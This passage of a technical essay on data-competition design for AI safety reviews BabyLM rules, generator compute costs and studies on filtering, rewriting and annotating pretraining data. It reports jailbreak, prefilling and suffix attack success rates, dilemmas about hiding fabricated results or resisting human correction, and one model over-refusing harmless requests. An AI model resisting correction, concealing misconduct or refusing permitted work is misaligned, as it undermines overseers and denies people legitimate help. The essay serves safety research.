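Some entrants trained on text that GPT-4 had written, according to *Findings of the Second BabyLM Challenge* (2024). Under the permissive reading, only the length of such text counts against an entrant's budget, although GPT-4's training data was far larger than any BabyLM corpus.

The organisers still saw no need to limit exposure. Choshen and colleagues mention internal results in which training for more than a couple of passes brought minor gains at most. But in a regression across that year's submissions, higher scores were associated with more training compute (p < 0.01) and with building a new dataset (p < 0.05). This doesn't prove that compute caused the gains, since teams with more compute may also have had more experience or better architectures, but the organisers changed the rules in response.

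### 2025: a cap on exposure and a list of teachers

*BabyLM Turns 3* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) caps the number of words a model may see in training, counting repeats, at 1 billion, or 100 million in the Strict-Small track. For most entrants this means ten passes over their corpus. The 2023 winner had used more than 40 times the new cap in one track and about 200 times in the other. The organisers introduced the cap because children don't hear the same input hundreds of times and because unlimited passes give well-funded groups an advantage. The 2023 results had already suggested both reasons.

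The organisers considered capping compute and decided against it. Operations are harder to count than words, and the extra work might put people off entering. It's also unclear whether entrants use more computation than a child's brain does. Without a cap, a rich team can afford to try many more settings before its final run, but the organisers reply that poorer teams can at least reuse the settings it finds.

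A competition with a fixed recipe doesn't need this cap, since every model trains on exactly B tokens and no team can raise its score by training for more passes. A well-funded team would spend its compute on preparing the data instead.

The 2025 edition also had an Interaction track, in which an outside model could act as a teacher. The words the teacher generated counted towards the learner's 100 million, but the teacher's training data did not. *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) lists the permitted teachers: three Llama models of up to 8 billion parameters, and any language model with fewer than 1 billion. In the organisers' baseline, the learner continued a passage, a teacher with 8 billion parameters corrected the continuation, and the learner trained first on the corrected text and then to prefer it to its own version.

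The old rule on helper models stayed in force alongside the new one. Oddly, this meant an entrant could use an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to label the nouns and verbs in a text, but not a small off-the-shelf program built for that job.

Interaction entries had access to a teacher, but none beat the models submitted to the Strict track, where scores were generally higher. This is weak evidence about how much a generator helps, because few teams entered the Interaction track and Strict entrants could also train on text from outside models if they took the permissive reading of the rules. With the exposure cap in place, the organisers no longer found what they call a "complete correlation" between compute and performance.

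### 2026: outside models in every main track

For 2026, Choshen and colleagues merged the Interaction track into Strict and Strict-Small because of the low number of entries and their results. Entrants in either track may now use an outside model from an approved list. In Strict, the learner may see at most 100 million distinct words, including any the outside model writes, and total exposure, counting repeats, is still capped at 1 billion words. The learner may send the outside model at most 100 million words and receive at most 100 million numerical rewards from it. The limits for Strict-Small are a tenth of these. A web search found no published results from this edition, so it's too early to say how the merged rules work in practice.

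| Edition and track | Distinct words | Exposure | Outside model's training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 Strict | supplied 100 million | no cap | no outside models |
| 2023 Loose | any 100 million, plus unlimited closed-system text | no cap | counts |
| 2024 Strict | any 100 million, plus closed-system text | no cap | counts, except perhaps if the model writes the 100 million |
| 2025 Interaction | any 100 million, including generated text | 1 billion | free for listed models |
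| 2026 Strict | any 100 million, including generated text | 1 billion | free for listed models, except in distillation |

None of these editions limits the generator's compute.

The exception for distillation needs some explanation. In ordinary training, a model learns from the word that actually came next. In distillation, it learns to match another model's probabilities for every possible next word. Write *p*(*w*) for the teacher's probability of the word *w* and *q*(*w*) for the learner's. Distillation minimises

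−Σ *p*(*w*) log *q*(*w*),

where the sum runs over all words. If the teacher instead writes a single word *w*, drawn at random according to *p*, the learner minimises −log *q*(*w*). The average of this second quantity over many draws is exactly the first quantity. Text written by the teacher therefore pushes the learner in the same direction as distillation does, but with more noise. After "The parcel never", the teacher might write "came", while its full probabilities would also show that "arrived" is nearly as likely.

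The 2026 rules bar an entrant from exposing the learner to the outside model's probabilities, internal states, weights or tokenizer. Anyone who wants to distil must count the teacher's training words towards the learner's limit, which excludes any Llama model. A teacher trained on the entrant's own 100 million words still seems acceptable, since the organisers let several models learn from the same text. This rule limits how much the learner can pick up from each word, but the teacher's knowledge still reaches the learner through the text it writes. (Elsewhere in the same call, the organisers describe distilling as fair, apparently in the looser sense of having a model write the corpus. A new competition should define the word.)

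Entrants may also fine-tune the outside model without restriction. A team could train it on a billion words of chosen text and then have it write a 100-million-word digest, and only the digest would count against the budget. The organisers require the team to submit the fine-tuning data and everything the models generated, so others can at least see how the team used them.

### What generation costs in compute

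For each token it reads or writes, a language model performs about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Training takes about six, because working out how to adjust the parameters costs roughly twice as much as making the prediction. At the smallest scale of DataComp-LM, one training run therefore costs about

6 × 412 million × 8.2 billion ≈ 2.0 × 10¹⁹ operations.

Now suppose a submitter rewrites the 5% of the training text that is harmful, about 0.4 billion tokens, at equal length. The generator reads 0.4 billion tokens and writes 0.4 billion, so with 7 billion parameters it needs

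2 × 7 billion × 0.8 billion ≈ 1.1 × 10¹⁹ operations,

or 0.55 of a training run. A generator with 70 billion parameters needs 1.1 × 10²⁰, or 5.5 training runs. (These formulas leave out some costs that grow with the length of the text. Generation also tends to use hardware less efficiently than training, so the difference in money may be larger.)

More generally, let *r* be the share of the budget that the submitter rewrites, *M* the number of parameters in the generator and *N* the number in the trained model. The generator's compute divided by the training compute is

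(2 × *M* × 2*r*B) / (6 × *N* × B) = (2/3) × *r* × *M*/*N*.

The budget cancels out, so the compute for generation relative to training depends mostly on the ratio of the generator's size to the trained model's. In this example, the two use equal compute when the generator has about 12.4 billion parameters. If the competition trained a 7-billion-parameter model, rewriting the same share of its data with a 7-billion-parameter generator would add only about 3% to the compute. Whether to count generation against the budget therefore matters most in small competitions, which are also the ones university groups can afford to enter.

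Submitters can use an outside model for jobs that take more compute than rewriting. The next table gives the compute needed for other jobs with the same 7-billion-parameter model.

| Job | Tokens read or written | Cost in training runs |
|---|---|---|
| Write 80,000 new documents of 1,000 tokens from short instructions | 0.08 billion | 0.06 |
| Rewrite 5% of the training text | 0.8 billion | 0.55 |
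| Read one document in ten and add 128 tokens | 0.9 billion | 0.6 |
| Check 8.2 billion tokens for harm | 8.2 billion | 5.7 |
| Check the whole pool for harm | 469 billion | 320 |

Adding comments takes slightly more compute than rewriting because the model reads twice as many documents, even though it writes only a quarter as much text. Finding the harmful documents takes about ten times as much compute as rewriting them if the same model does both. A submitter can avoid most of that compute by using a much smaller classifier to find them. Still, a rule that counted only generated text against the budget would leave out the largest use of compute in the table.

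Word counts also exclude discarded drafts. If the 7-billion-parameter generator writes five versions of each harmful document and the submitter keeps the best one, the training set stays the same length, but generation now takes about as much compute as 1.7 training runs.

The compute required makes BabyLM's closed system from 2023 look much less attractive. In a competition like DataComp-LM, entrants would have to train a generator on the pool alone. Training a 7-billion-parameter model on all 469 billion tokens would take about 2.0 × 10²² operations, nearly a thousand times as many as the run that the competition scores. The generator would contain no information from outside the pool, but hardly any entrants would have enough compute to train it. The organisers could train one themselves and give it to everyone.

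### Should submitters pay for generation?

One reason to count generation against the budget is that teams with more money would otherwise have an advantage. They could run a 70-billion-parameter model over their data, keep the best of many drafts and repeat the process until the score improves, while other teams couldn't. BabyLM caps exposure to reduce this kind of advantage. Counting compute would also let organisers test whether a given amount of computation improves a model more when used for cleaning the data or for longer training, which would be useful for developers to know.

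However, a training run benefits only the model it produces, while anyone can reuse generated text once its author releases it. If 20 teams train on the same rewritten documents, the large generator's computation, equivalent to 5.5 training runs, works out to less than 0.3 runs per team. BabyLM already works somewhat like this, since the organisers have made datasets from earlier editions public and allow new entrants to train on them. Reuse makes it hard to decide whose budget the computation should count against. If it counts only against the first team's budget, every team has a reason to wait for someone else's data. If it counts against the budget of every team that uses the text, later teams lose budget for computation they didn't run.

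The argument from reuse is weaker for safety data that is too dangerous to publish, because rival teams can't share the compute spent generating it. Counting this compute against the budget also requires knowing the generator's size, which companies often keep secret for commercial models. An organiser who counts it would probably have to restrict entrants to models whose size is public, and a list of approved models would then be simpler.

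The other argument for counting generated text against the budget is that a generator can put a stronger model's knowledge and values into the data. In the rewritten forum post about refunds, for example, the developer's safety training may have shaped the added comment that the trick is fraud. If two teams use the same method with generators from different companies, the team with the better-behaved generator may produce the safer model. That team's score would then partly reflect the company's post-training, which the other team had no access to.

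BabyLM's tests cover things like grammar, world knowledge and resemblance to human readers, so its results are of little use for estimating the size of this effect. In Kang and colleagues' experiments on capabilities, the choice of rewriting model affected the scores, so it could matter in a safety contest too.

Counting compute against the budget would not solve this problem, because a 7-billion-parameter generator takes the same compute to run whether it has had excellent safety training or none. Counting the generator's training data would not help either, because it would exclude practically every useful model but admit one trained on a few million words of hateful text. An approved list narrows the differences between teams, but BabyLM's list still lets one team choose a model with 8 billion parameters and another a model with less than 1 billion, and each may fine-tune its choice on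 anything. To compare methods fairly, organisers would have to give every team the same generator and forbid fine-tuning it.

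## What can be compared when submitters may only remove or repeat documents?

Giving every team the same generator keeps a contest's results from depending on outside models, but forbidding new text is simpler. If submitters may only remove or repeat pool documents, as in DataComp's filtering track, an entry is a list of document identifiers with a count for each, and organizers don't have to check who wrote the text.

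Such lists are good for comparing filters. Suppose a classifier gives each document a harm score between 0 and 1, and one team drops everything above 0.9 while another drops everything above 0.5. The second team's list is a subset of the first team's, so the organisers can identify exactly which documents only the first team kept. They can also compare two classifiers that remove the same number of documents under the same definition of harm, or compare two definitions, such as "advice on committing fraud" and "anything about fraud".

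The lists act on whole documents, so a filter that deletes single sentences can't be entered. Web pools also contain many near-copies, so a submitter who removes one copy of a dangerous document may leave several others in place. Fang, Pouransari and colleagues (2025) found in *Datasets, Documents, and Repetitions* that near-duplicates made up 33% of one version of DataComp-LM's own filtered dataset, and 83% of a version built from 20 times as many web files.

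### Filtering out dangerous knowledge

The most detailed safety test of removal concerns biology. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) wanted to release open-weight models, which anyone can download and retrain, without giving away knowledge that could help someone build a biological weapon. They measured this knowledge indirectly with WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test whose questions are harmless in themselves but cover subjects close to the dangerous knowledge.

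The filter has two stages. It first flags any document that contains at least two terms from a technical list, and a small classifier then judges the flagged documents. The "strong" version skips the classifier and deletes every flagged document, which removed 8.42% of documents in the main part of pretraining and 9.36% in midtraining (a late part of pretraining with a different data mix). The "weak" version treats the main part the same way but uses the classifier in midtraining. It removed 4.96% of midtraining documents and replaced them with flagged documents that the classifier had cleared, so that the share of scientific text stayed about the same.

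Each model had 6.9 billion parameters and trained on 550 billion tokens. EleutherAI, the research group that trained them, adds in a shorter account, *Deep Ignorance*, that all hyperparameters were identical, so the experiment was close to a data competition with three entries.

| Training data | Biothreat proxy, multiple choice | Biothreat proxy, no options shown | MMLU | Average of four general tests |
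|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 43.0% | 36.3% | 44.9% | 56.0% |
| Strong filter | 35.4% | 24.4% | 43.2% | 55.5% |
| Weak filter | 34.0% | 26.8% | 44.8% | 57.9% |

Guessing would score 25% on both biothreat tests. In the second, the model sees the four options separately, and the one it gives the highest probability counts as its answer. The first test leaves out 405 questions that three other models had answered correctly from the options alone. A contest that measures what models don't know needs this kind of filtering, because otherwise a model could look knowledgeable just by being good at guessing.

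It is safer to conclude that filtering did no visible harm to general ability than that the weak filter improved it. Nearly all of the weak filter's apparent gain comes from one test, predicting the last word of a passage. The unfiltered model scored 47.1% on that test in this comparison and 51.9% in another of the same paper's experiments.

O'Brien and colleagues then attacked the models by fine-tuning them on about 300 million tokens of biothreat-related papers. The filtered models learned some of the material but still performed worse than the unfiltered model. The researchers compared filtering with circuit breaking, a post-training method that scrambles a model's internal activity when a forbidden topic comes up. The protection from circuit breaking disappeared quickly, even under fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text. Filtering did little when the prompt contained a passage with the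 answer, because the filtered models could still use information from the prompt that they had not learned in training.

It is less clear what the filter removed. On a labelled test set, the list of terms caught 98% of the target documents, but only 44% of the documents it flagged were target documents. More than a third of that test set was target material. The share on the web must be far lower, so the strong filter probably deleted a lot of harmless text about biology and medicine.

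Over 90% of documents contained too few of the listed terms to need the classifier, and even the most compute-intensive version of the filter used less than 1% of the training compute.

Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, ran a similar experiment at Anthropic, on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A classifier scored every document, and they removed those above a threshold. They filled the gap from a larger pool, so that the filtered and unfiltered sets had the same number of examples. Accuracy on questions about dangerous knowledge fell from 33.7% to 30.8%, with no significant drop on the harmless tests. They describe this as a 33% reduction, because what counts is the distance above guessing:

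(30.8 − 25) / (33.7 − 25) ≈ 0.67.

By the same formula, the strong filter in *Deep Ignorance* cut the multiple-choice score by 42% and the weak one by 50%. The tests and models differ, so this doesn't show which group had the better filter. Chen and colleagues don't report what share of documents they removed, how many parameters the model had or how long they trained it. A competition would record all of this.

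Their most useful result for an organiser is that classifiers that score well on labelled documents can still make a bad filter for training data. They first compared six detection methods on labelled documents. A large model with written instructions did best, scoring 0.96 on F1 (a measure that combines how much harmful text a method finds with how often its flags are right). A small fine-tuned model came second with 0.94 and needed little enough compute to run on every document. But when they added the large model as a second check on the small one, the resulting filter slightly raised the trained model's dangerous knowledge instead of lowering it. They suspect that their labelled documents, which were synthetic, differ too much from real web pages. A contest therefore needs to train a model on each filter's output.

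If the pool is public, anyone can use a published list of kept documents to work out which ones were removed as too dangerous. O'Brien and colleagues took the precaution of not releasing the documents they had removed. A contest on weapons knowledge should probably keep its lists private too, even if it requires submitters to publish them for other topics.

### Toxic text that made a model easier to fix

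For general toxicity, the evidence supports the opposite conclusion. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025; a different Li from DataComp-LM's) trained models with 1 billion parameters on C4, a cleaned web dataset, to which they added text from 4chan, a forum known for abuse. The 4chan text made up between 0% and 25% of the training data. They then tried several ways of making each model less toxic and scored its output from 0 to 100, where higher is worse. The table shows results on ToxiGen, a set of prompts that includes hostile text about 13 demographic groups.

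| Treatment after pretraining | Clean data | 10% toxic data |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| An instruction to be respectful | 32.1 | 29.1 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 39.3 | 37.6 |
| Preference training (DPO) | 38.9 | 27.5 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 |

The toxic data improved every treated model but made the untreated one worse. With steering, the benefit peaked at a toxic share of about 10%.

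Steering finds a direction in the model's internal activity that corresponds to toxicity, and shifts the activity away from it while the model writes. This works best when no other concept lies along nearly the same direction. If *v*ᵢ is the direction of concept *i*, with length 1, Li and colleagues define its entanglement as

maxⱼ |*v*ᵢ · *v*ⱼ|, taken over all other concepts *j*.

A value near 1 means that pushing on one concept also pushes on another. In a toy model with more concepts than dimensions, a rare concept was highly entangled and became less so as they added examples of it. They hypothesize that a model trained on clean text has no clear direction for toxicity, so steering it damages other things. As evidence, simple classifiers using the 1-billion-parameter model's internal activity detected toxic text slightly better when the model's training data included 4chan.

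Strong steering also made both models worse at predicting ordinary text, which the table doesn't show, and the model trained on toxic data was damaged more. It is fairer to compare the two models at equal damage. On ToxiGen, the toxic-data model is still clearly better, because weak steering brought it to 16.3 with less damage than the clean model suffered in reaching 19.8. On a second set of prompts, the steered models were nearly tied at equal damage, though after preference training the toxic-data model scored much lower than the clean one (13.0 against 29.7). With strong steering, adversarial prompts succeeded 38.5% of the time against the toxic-data model and 46% against the clean one, but that difference is only 15 prompts out of 200 and could be luck.

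The experiment's training budget also varied, from 20.1 to 25.7 billion tokens, because Li and colleagues kept the amount of clean text constant and added 4chan text to it. That design suited their question by ruling out harm from losing clean text. In a competition, the toxic documents would have to displace other text. A filter-only track could test that, if the organisers are willing to let a submitter seek out toxic text.

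Maini and colleagues trained models on data filtered more broadly for harmful content. They also found that these models were sometimes easier to attack after safety training than models trained on unfiltered data. O'Brien and colleagues ran further attacks on the same models and found that filtering didn't consistently help them resist harmful fine-tuning.

### Does filtering work for knowledge and fail for behaviour?

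O'Brien and colleagues suggest that the two sets of results fit together. Scientific knowledge is precise and comes from few documents, so a model that never reads them can't easily work it out. Toxicity, or a willingness to help with harm, takes no special knowledge, and a model may need to recognise such behaviour to avoid it. This explanation was still speculation when O'Brien, Casper and colleagues published *Deep Ignorance* at ICLR in 2026.

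Some of the evidence fits a split between knowledge and behaviour. The model trained only on C4 had seen very little toxic text but still scored 41.4 on ToxiGen, so toxic behaviour survived filtering in a way that the biology facts didn't. But that model was less toxic than the others before detoxification. Removal helped in both cases when measured straight after pretraining, and for toxicity the order reversed only after researchers tried to detoxify the models. The split could therefore come from when the researchers measured and have little to do with the difference between knowledge and behaviour.

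O'Brien and colleagues also applied circuit breaking to their filtered models. The combination resisted some attacks better than either method alone and was about as good on the rest, so for biology, removing the text didn't make the later treatment work worse. This partly supports their explanation, but the studies still differ in model size, length of training, treatment and tests. I consider the explanation only plausible, but a contest could test it cheaply. Organisers could take one pool, remove a body of specific knowledge in one run and general toxicity in another, and give both models the same post-training, with tests before and after.

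Many alignment targets fall between the two categories. Chen and colleagues propose filtering out papers that describe how AI systems could deceive or sabotage, and expect this might make models both less able and less inclined to do so. *Alignment Pretraining* and *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* each include a filtered model, but mainly as a baseline for other operations. The filter in *Alignment Pretraining* removed discussion of AI.

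### Who gets filtered out

Filters also delete mentions of named people. In *What Are They Filtering Out?*, Stranisci and Hardmeier (2026) ran seven published filters over samples of Common Crawl and counted the mentions each one deleted. They grouped the people by gender and by origin, using "post-colonial" for people from formerly colonised countries and some minorities in Western ones.

| Filter | Western men | Post-colonial men | Western women | Post-colonial women |
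|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word list, mainly sexual terms | 2.3% | 1.6% | 4.2% | 3.0% |
| Word list, hate speech | 0.4% | 0.6% | 0.5% | 0.9% |
| Toxicity classifier (Perspective) | 0.11% | 0.11% | 0.13% | 0.11% |
| Toxicity classifier (FastText) | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.9% | 0.7% |
| Toxicity classifier (profanity-check) | 0.21% | 0.22% | 0.89% | 0.52% |
| Quality filter modelled on Wikipedia | 15.1% | 17.2% | 12.7% | 11.2% |
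| Quality filter modelled on links from Reddit | 44.6% | 42.6% | 33.1% | 33.4% |

All five filters aimed at harm removed mentions of women at a higher overall rate than mentions of men, although the gap for Perspective is negligible. This is partly because of pornography, since "pornographic actor" was the most common occupation among the Western women whose mentions were removed. The effect on the whole dataset is small. The first word list, which had the largest effect of the five, lowered women's share of mentions from 21.5% to 21.2%. But women were already badly under-represented, and a stricter filter of the same kind could lower their share further.

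The filters also differ in which sentences they flag as harmful. Profanity-check flagged only 35.8% of the sentences that FastText flagged. The quality filters cannot replace either of these. The one modelled on Reddit links kept 55% of all sentences but 69.3% of the harmful ones, so its output contained a higher proportion of harmful text than its input.

Stranisci and Hardmeier trained no models and counted only people with an entry in Wikidata, a public database, so their study doesn't show how a filtered model would treat anyone. But organisers could run the same count on every submitted list before training starts and publish the result next to the safety score.

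### The refill problem

Because the budget is fixed, any text a filter removes must be replaced. In the two biology experiments, Chen and colleagues added fresh documents, while O'Brien and colleagues mostly repeated the remaining ones, training for slightly more than one pass. If a filter removes a share *q* of a pool exactly as large as the budget, the model makes 1/(1 − *q*) passes over the rest, or 1.09 passes for *q* = 8.42%. If the deleted documents were of average length, about 42 billion of the 500 billion tokens were repeats.

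To measure the effect of repetition, Fang and colleagues trained models with 12.6 billion parameters on 252 billion tokens each, using fewer distinct documents and more passes each time. The score on DataComp-LM's core tests was 0.550 after one pass over fresh text, 0.541 after two passes, 0.532 after five and 0.489 after ten. Two full passes lowered the score by only 0.009, so 1.09 passes should barely lower it. The stable general scores in *Deep Ignorance* are consistent with this, and repetition is unlikely to have caused the fall in biothreat knowledge.

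A fixed training recipe penalises a strict filter that leaves little text, even if the text is excellent. Fang and colleagues recovered much of the performance lost at ten passes, from 0.489 to 0.523, by doubling the weight decay, a setting that pulls the model's parameters towards zero and so discourages memorisation. With that change, ten passes over the best tenth of a dataset beat one pass over the whole. Submitters in a data competition can't make this change, because weight decay is part of the recipe. Organisers could reduce the penalty by publishing a rule, the same for everyone, that sets the weight decay from the number of passes.

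To separate the choice of documents from the effects of the refill, organisers can run a control that deletes the same number of tokens at random and refills the gap in the same way. Then

*S*(filtered) − *S*(unfiltered) = [*S*(filtered) − *S*(random)] + [*S*(random) − *S*(unfiltered)].

The first bracket is the effect of which documents the submitter removed, and the second is the effect of having less distinct text. In a pool 57 times the budget, like DataComp-LM's, deleting documents at random and refilling with fresh ones just produces another random sample. The second bracket is then zero apart from noise, and the unfiltered baseline can serve as the control. A separate random-deletion control matters when the pool is barely larger than the budget, as in DataComp, or when a filter is so strict that even a large pool has too little text left to fill the budget.

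Comparing a biology filter with random deletion doesn't show whether the filter worked because it removed dangerous material or because it removed biology in general. Testing that requires a second control that deletes as much harmless biology as the filter deletes text. Both controls require training a model, and one run at the scale of *Deep Ignorance* takes about 15,600 GPU-hours, or five days on 128 Nvidia H100 chips. Organisers would therefore do better to run the controls once and share them than to ask every team to run its own.

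### Repeating good examples

A filter-only rule is also less negative than its name suggests. Submitters who want a model to read more about well-behaved AI systems can pick out every such document in the pool and list it several times. If these documents make up a share *a* of the pool, the pool is 57 times the budget and each document may appear *k* times, they can fill at most

57 × *a* × *k*

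of the budget. Four copies of each document cut the share needed to reach 1% from 0.018%, the earlier figure for single use, to 0.0044%. At DataComp-LM's smallest scale that is about 20 million tokens, or some 20,000 documents of 1,000 tokens, out of 469 billion tokens.

Four copies is a reasonable starting limit. Fang and colleagues cite earlier work in which repeated text was nearly as good as new text for up to about four passes. Their own experiments with individual documents suggest that repetition helps mainly when good text is scarce. When they selected 138 billion tokens from 3.8 trillion, taking the best documents once scored 46.1, and taking fewer of them four times scored 44.6. When they selected the same amount from only 280 billion, the best scheme used up to five copies of the top documents. These scores measure capability, and the right number of copies for shaping a model's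 behaviour could be quite different.

Repeating documents about honest AI systems needs a control too, because it also increases the amount of training text about AI in general and in whatever style those documents share, perhaps science fiction or company press releases. The comparison run should repeat an equal number of AI documents chosen without regard to how the AI behaves.

Repeating documents can only amplify what people have already written. If *a* is 0.0001%, ten copies of every relevant document still fill less than 0.06% of the budget. If the pool has no story in which an AI system reports its own mistake to the people in charge, submitters cannot add one by listing document identifiers.

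## What changes when submitters may rewrite or annotate documents?

Submitters who may edit pool documents can rewrite a harmful page instead of deleting it. They can also annotate it, leaving the text in place and adding a comment.

The two operations teach a model different things. Training on a document *d* lowers the loss −log *p*(*d*), where *p*(*d*) is the probability that the model assigns to the text. If *d*′ is the rewritten document and *a* is the comment, the loss becomes

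- −log *p*(*d*′) with rewriting, and
- −log *p*(*d*) − log *p*(*a* | *d*) with annotation.

A model trained on rewritten documents never learns to produce the original text, while one trained on annotated documents learns to produce both the original text and the comments that go with it. Annotation makes the model safer only if learning to write the comments also changes how it answers people, and the formula doesn't guarantee that.

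### Rewriting harmful pages

Maini and colleagues' pipeline starts with a safety scorer. They trained a small classifier on 10,000 web texts that GPT-4 had scored for harm from 0 to 5. Both this classifier and a general language model following written instructions scored each page, and the pipeline kept the higher score to miss as few harmful pages as possible.

Llama 3.1 8B then rewrote the unsafe pages, using 12 prompts for formats such as podcasts and classroom lectures. Its instructions were to give context before a sensitive idea, explain why the idea is sensitive, and make each sentence safe to read on its own. This produced about 100 billion tokens.

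One of the paper's examples is a page from an image library, showing a postcard of the 1920 lynchings in Duluth, Minnesota. In the rewritten version, a child asks about the picture and a parent explains what lynching was and how it came out of racism. The pipeline is supposed to preserve information, but neither the town nor the year appears in the excerpt printed in the paper. The rewrite also dropped irrelevant website text, such as "13 images" and an invitation to post a comment.

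Maini and colleagues made two more datasets from harmful material. For RefuseWeb, they turned pages scored 4 or 5 into dialogues in which one speaker asks for something harmful and the other politely declines and explains why. They often replaced the labels "User" and "Assistant" with personal names or with roles such as student and teacher. Moral Education presents ethical lessons in the style of blogs and articles. Such texts can keep little of the source page beyond its topic, so a competition would have to decide whether they still count as rewrites.

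The resulting models cut the attack success rate from 38.8% to 8.4%. That drop also reflects filtering and a tag on harmful text, so it doesn't show how much the rewriting contributed.

Some of the safety of the released model, SafeLM, also comes from its post-training. Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, found that it refused 33.2% of harmless requests that sounded sensitive, compared with 13.6% to 17.2% for their own models of the same size. When they applied their own post-training to SafeLM's pretrained version, it refused 17.3% of these requests, but attacks succeeded more often. *Beyond Safe Data* reports that SafeLM scored 13% on a test of following instructions, against 27% for an ordinary baseline, and attributes the low score to excessive refusals.

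### Comments based on a constitution

Minder and colleagues tested annotation on a larger scale. They ran the SafeLM classifier over a 500-billion-token web corpus and selected every document that scored 3 or more. They added an equal amount of harmless text so that comments wouldn't appear only next to harmful material. The selection came to 51.4 million documents, about a tenth of the corpus.

The model Qwen3.5-35B-A3B read each of these documents up to a random point and wrote a comment there. It worked from a constitution of 35 articles on subjects such as honesty, autonomy and the use of power. The comments are in the first person, cite articles by number and average 53 tokens. For the forum post about refunds, a comment might be "I see this as stealing from the shop by lying to it", followed by the number of an article on honesty. The comments make up 0.55% of the training text, but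 writing them took about 13,000 GPU-hours, twice as many as training the largest model.

The researchers trained 1.7-billion-parameter models on 100 billion tokens and 3-billion-parameter models on the full 500 billion. They then gave every model the same post-training on 300,000 conversations, with answers written by the same generator from the same constitution. The table shows how much better models did with comments throughout pretraining than without any.

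| Test | Gain at 1.7 billion parameters | Gain at 3 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Questions on the constitution | 11 points | 11.5 points |
| The hardest of these questions | about 6 points | about 18 points |
| Risky choices avoided in moral dilemmas | 2.2 points | 18.2 points |

The first test has 678 questions, each describing a situation and offering four possible actions, so guessing would score 25%. The model doesn't see the constitution. At the larger size, the model with comments scored 66.7% and the one without scored 55.2%. Because the questions come from the same constitution as the comments, a gain shows that the model learned what the comments taught, whether or not those lessons are good.

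The dilemmas are a more independent test, since other researchers wrote them. In one, an AI system discovers fabricated results in the trial of a life-saving drug and must either report the fabrication or hide it to keep the drug available. Minder and colleagues checked the dataset's labels for risky behaviour, found that only 42.8% were clearly correct, and used only those. The ranking of the models was the same with the original labels.

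The result reversed in one category of dilemma, where the model without comments was the least likely to resist human correction. Organizers of a safety contest would want to report this category separately, because the reversal is not visible in the overall average and a model that resists correction is hard to fix when something else goes wrong.

Annotation helped more on the dilemmas at 3 billion parameters than at 1.7 billion, where the effect was barely visible. That is encouraging for the method, but a competition run on small models could miss the effect. DataComp-LM's smallest scale uses a model much smaller than 1.7 billion parameters and less than a tenth of the training text, so organizers working at that scale could easily conclude that annotation has no effect on moral choices.

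All the annotated models also resisted jailbreaks better than the baselines, but some of the tests left little room for improvement. Two of the eight attacks succeeded on fewer than 1% of prompts on average, while the strongest, in which another model keeps revising its request, succeeded on 45%. The comments generally helped most against strong attacks, but the strongest was an exception. The confidence intervals cover only variation between test prompts, not variation between repeated training runs of the same model.

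### A weak filter as the rival

Minder and colleagues also trained a filtered model, which learned nothing from the documents the classifier had flagged. At the smaller size, it scored 30% on the constitution questions, compared with 26% for the unfiltered model and 37% for the annotated one. With 678 questions, the four-point difference between the filtered and unfiltered models could easily be luck.

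The filter was poor, so this result doesn't mean that filtering doesn't work. The researchers had Claude Opus 4.6 rescore a sample of the flagged documents. Of the 975 that the classifier had given the top score, Claude gave only 2.7% that score and rated 61% harmless. Typical false alarms were domain registration records, search-engine spam and source code. Of the documents with a score of 3, the largest flagged group, 85% dropped below the threshold for harm. The audit covered only flagged documents, so it doesn't measure how much harmful text the filter missed.

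The filtered model also learned from 5.5% fewer tokens, because the researchers switched off learning on the flagged documents without adding others. In a data competition, the submitter would have replaced those documents.

Still, the audit suggests that false alarms do less damage with annotation than with filtering. A filter that wrongly flags a page deletes all of it, about 1,000 tokens on average in this corpus, while an annotator only adds a short and probably unnecessary comment.

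### Which part of the comment matters?

To find out, the researchers varied the comments at the smaller size. Several changes brought the score on the constitution questions back to about that of the model without comments:

- replacing the comments with short summaries of the documents
- writing them in the third person
- training on the comments but not on the text of the harmful documents.

The summaries are this study's closest equivalent to a matched control, a comparison run that applies the same operation without the safety content. A generator still added a short text to each selected document, but the text contained no values. With summaries, the gain on the constitution questions nearly disappeared, so it probably came from the comments' content. The summaries did make the model slightly more resistant to jailbreaks, so part of the gain in jailbreak resistance may have little to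 do with values.

The third-person result is harder to explain, because those comments expressed the same values. Perhaps the model has to connect the comments with its own later answers, which were also in the first person. If so, reading a lot of moral judgement isn't enough.

The last change removes −log *p*(*d*) from the loss for harmful documents and keeps −log *p*(*a* | *d*). Its failure suggests that learning the harmful text helps the model learn from the comment. This fits the earlier finding that some toxic text from 4chan made a model easier to detoxify. But the scores in these experiments are close to the 25% expected from guessing, so the experiments are worth repeating with a larger model.

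### Verdicts every hundred words

*Beyond Safe Data*, which is on the programme of the 2026 ICML machine learning conference, proposes a much simpler kind of annotation. A program splits each document into segments of up to 100 words. After each segment, a classifier with 0.6 billion parameters adds a verdict of "Safe", or of "Unsafe" with a category such as "Violent". Each unsafe verdict is followed by a marker that ends the text. The same verdicts appear in the post-training answers. If the finished model writes something harmful, it should therefore label the text unsafe within 100 words and stop.

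The researchers trained models with 1.7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of educational web text, then attacked them in two ways. In a prefilling attack, the attacker writes the first few characters of a helpful answer, and the model has to continue it. In a suffix attack, a program searches for a string of words that makes the model comply when added to the request. The table shows how often the models complied with harmful requests, depending on which stage of training included the verdicts.

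| Verdicts in | Prefilling attack | Suffix attack (AdvBench) | Suffix attack (DirectHarm4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither stage | 64.2% | 35.7% | 21.2% |
| Pretraining only | 65.5% | 60.2% | 22.4% |
| Post-training only | 17.7% | 7.4% | 4.9% |
| Both stages | 7.5% | 1.6% | 2.9% |

Verdicts in pretraining helped only when post-training used them too. On one test, verdicts in pretraining alone were associated with a much higher failure rate. When both stages used verdicts, post-training accounted for most of the improvement, and including them in pretraining cut the remaining failures by roughly 40% to 80%.

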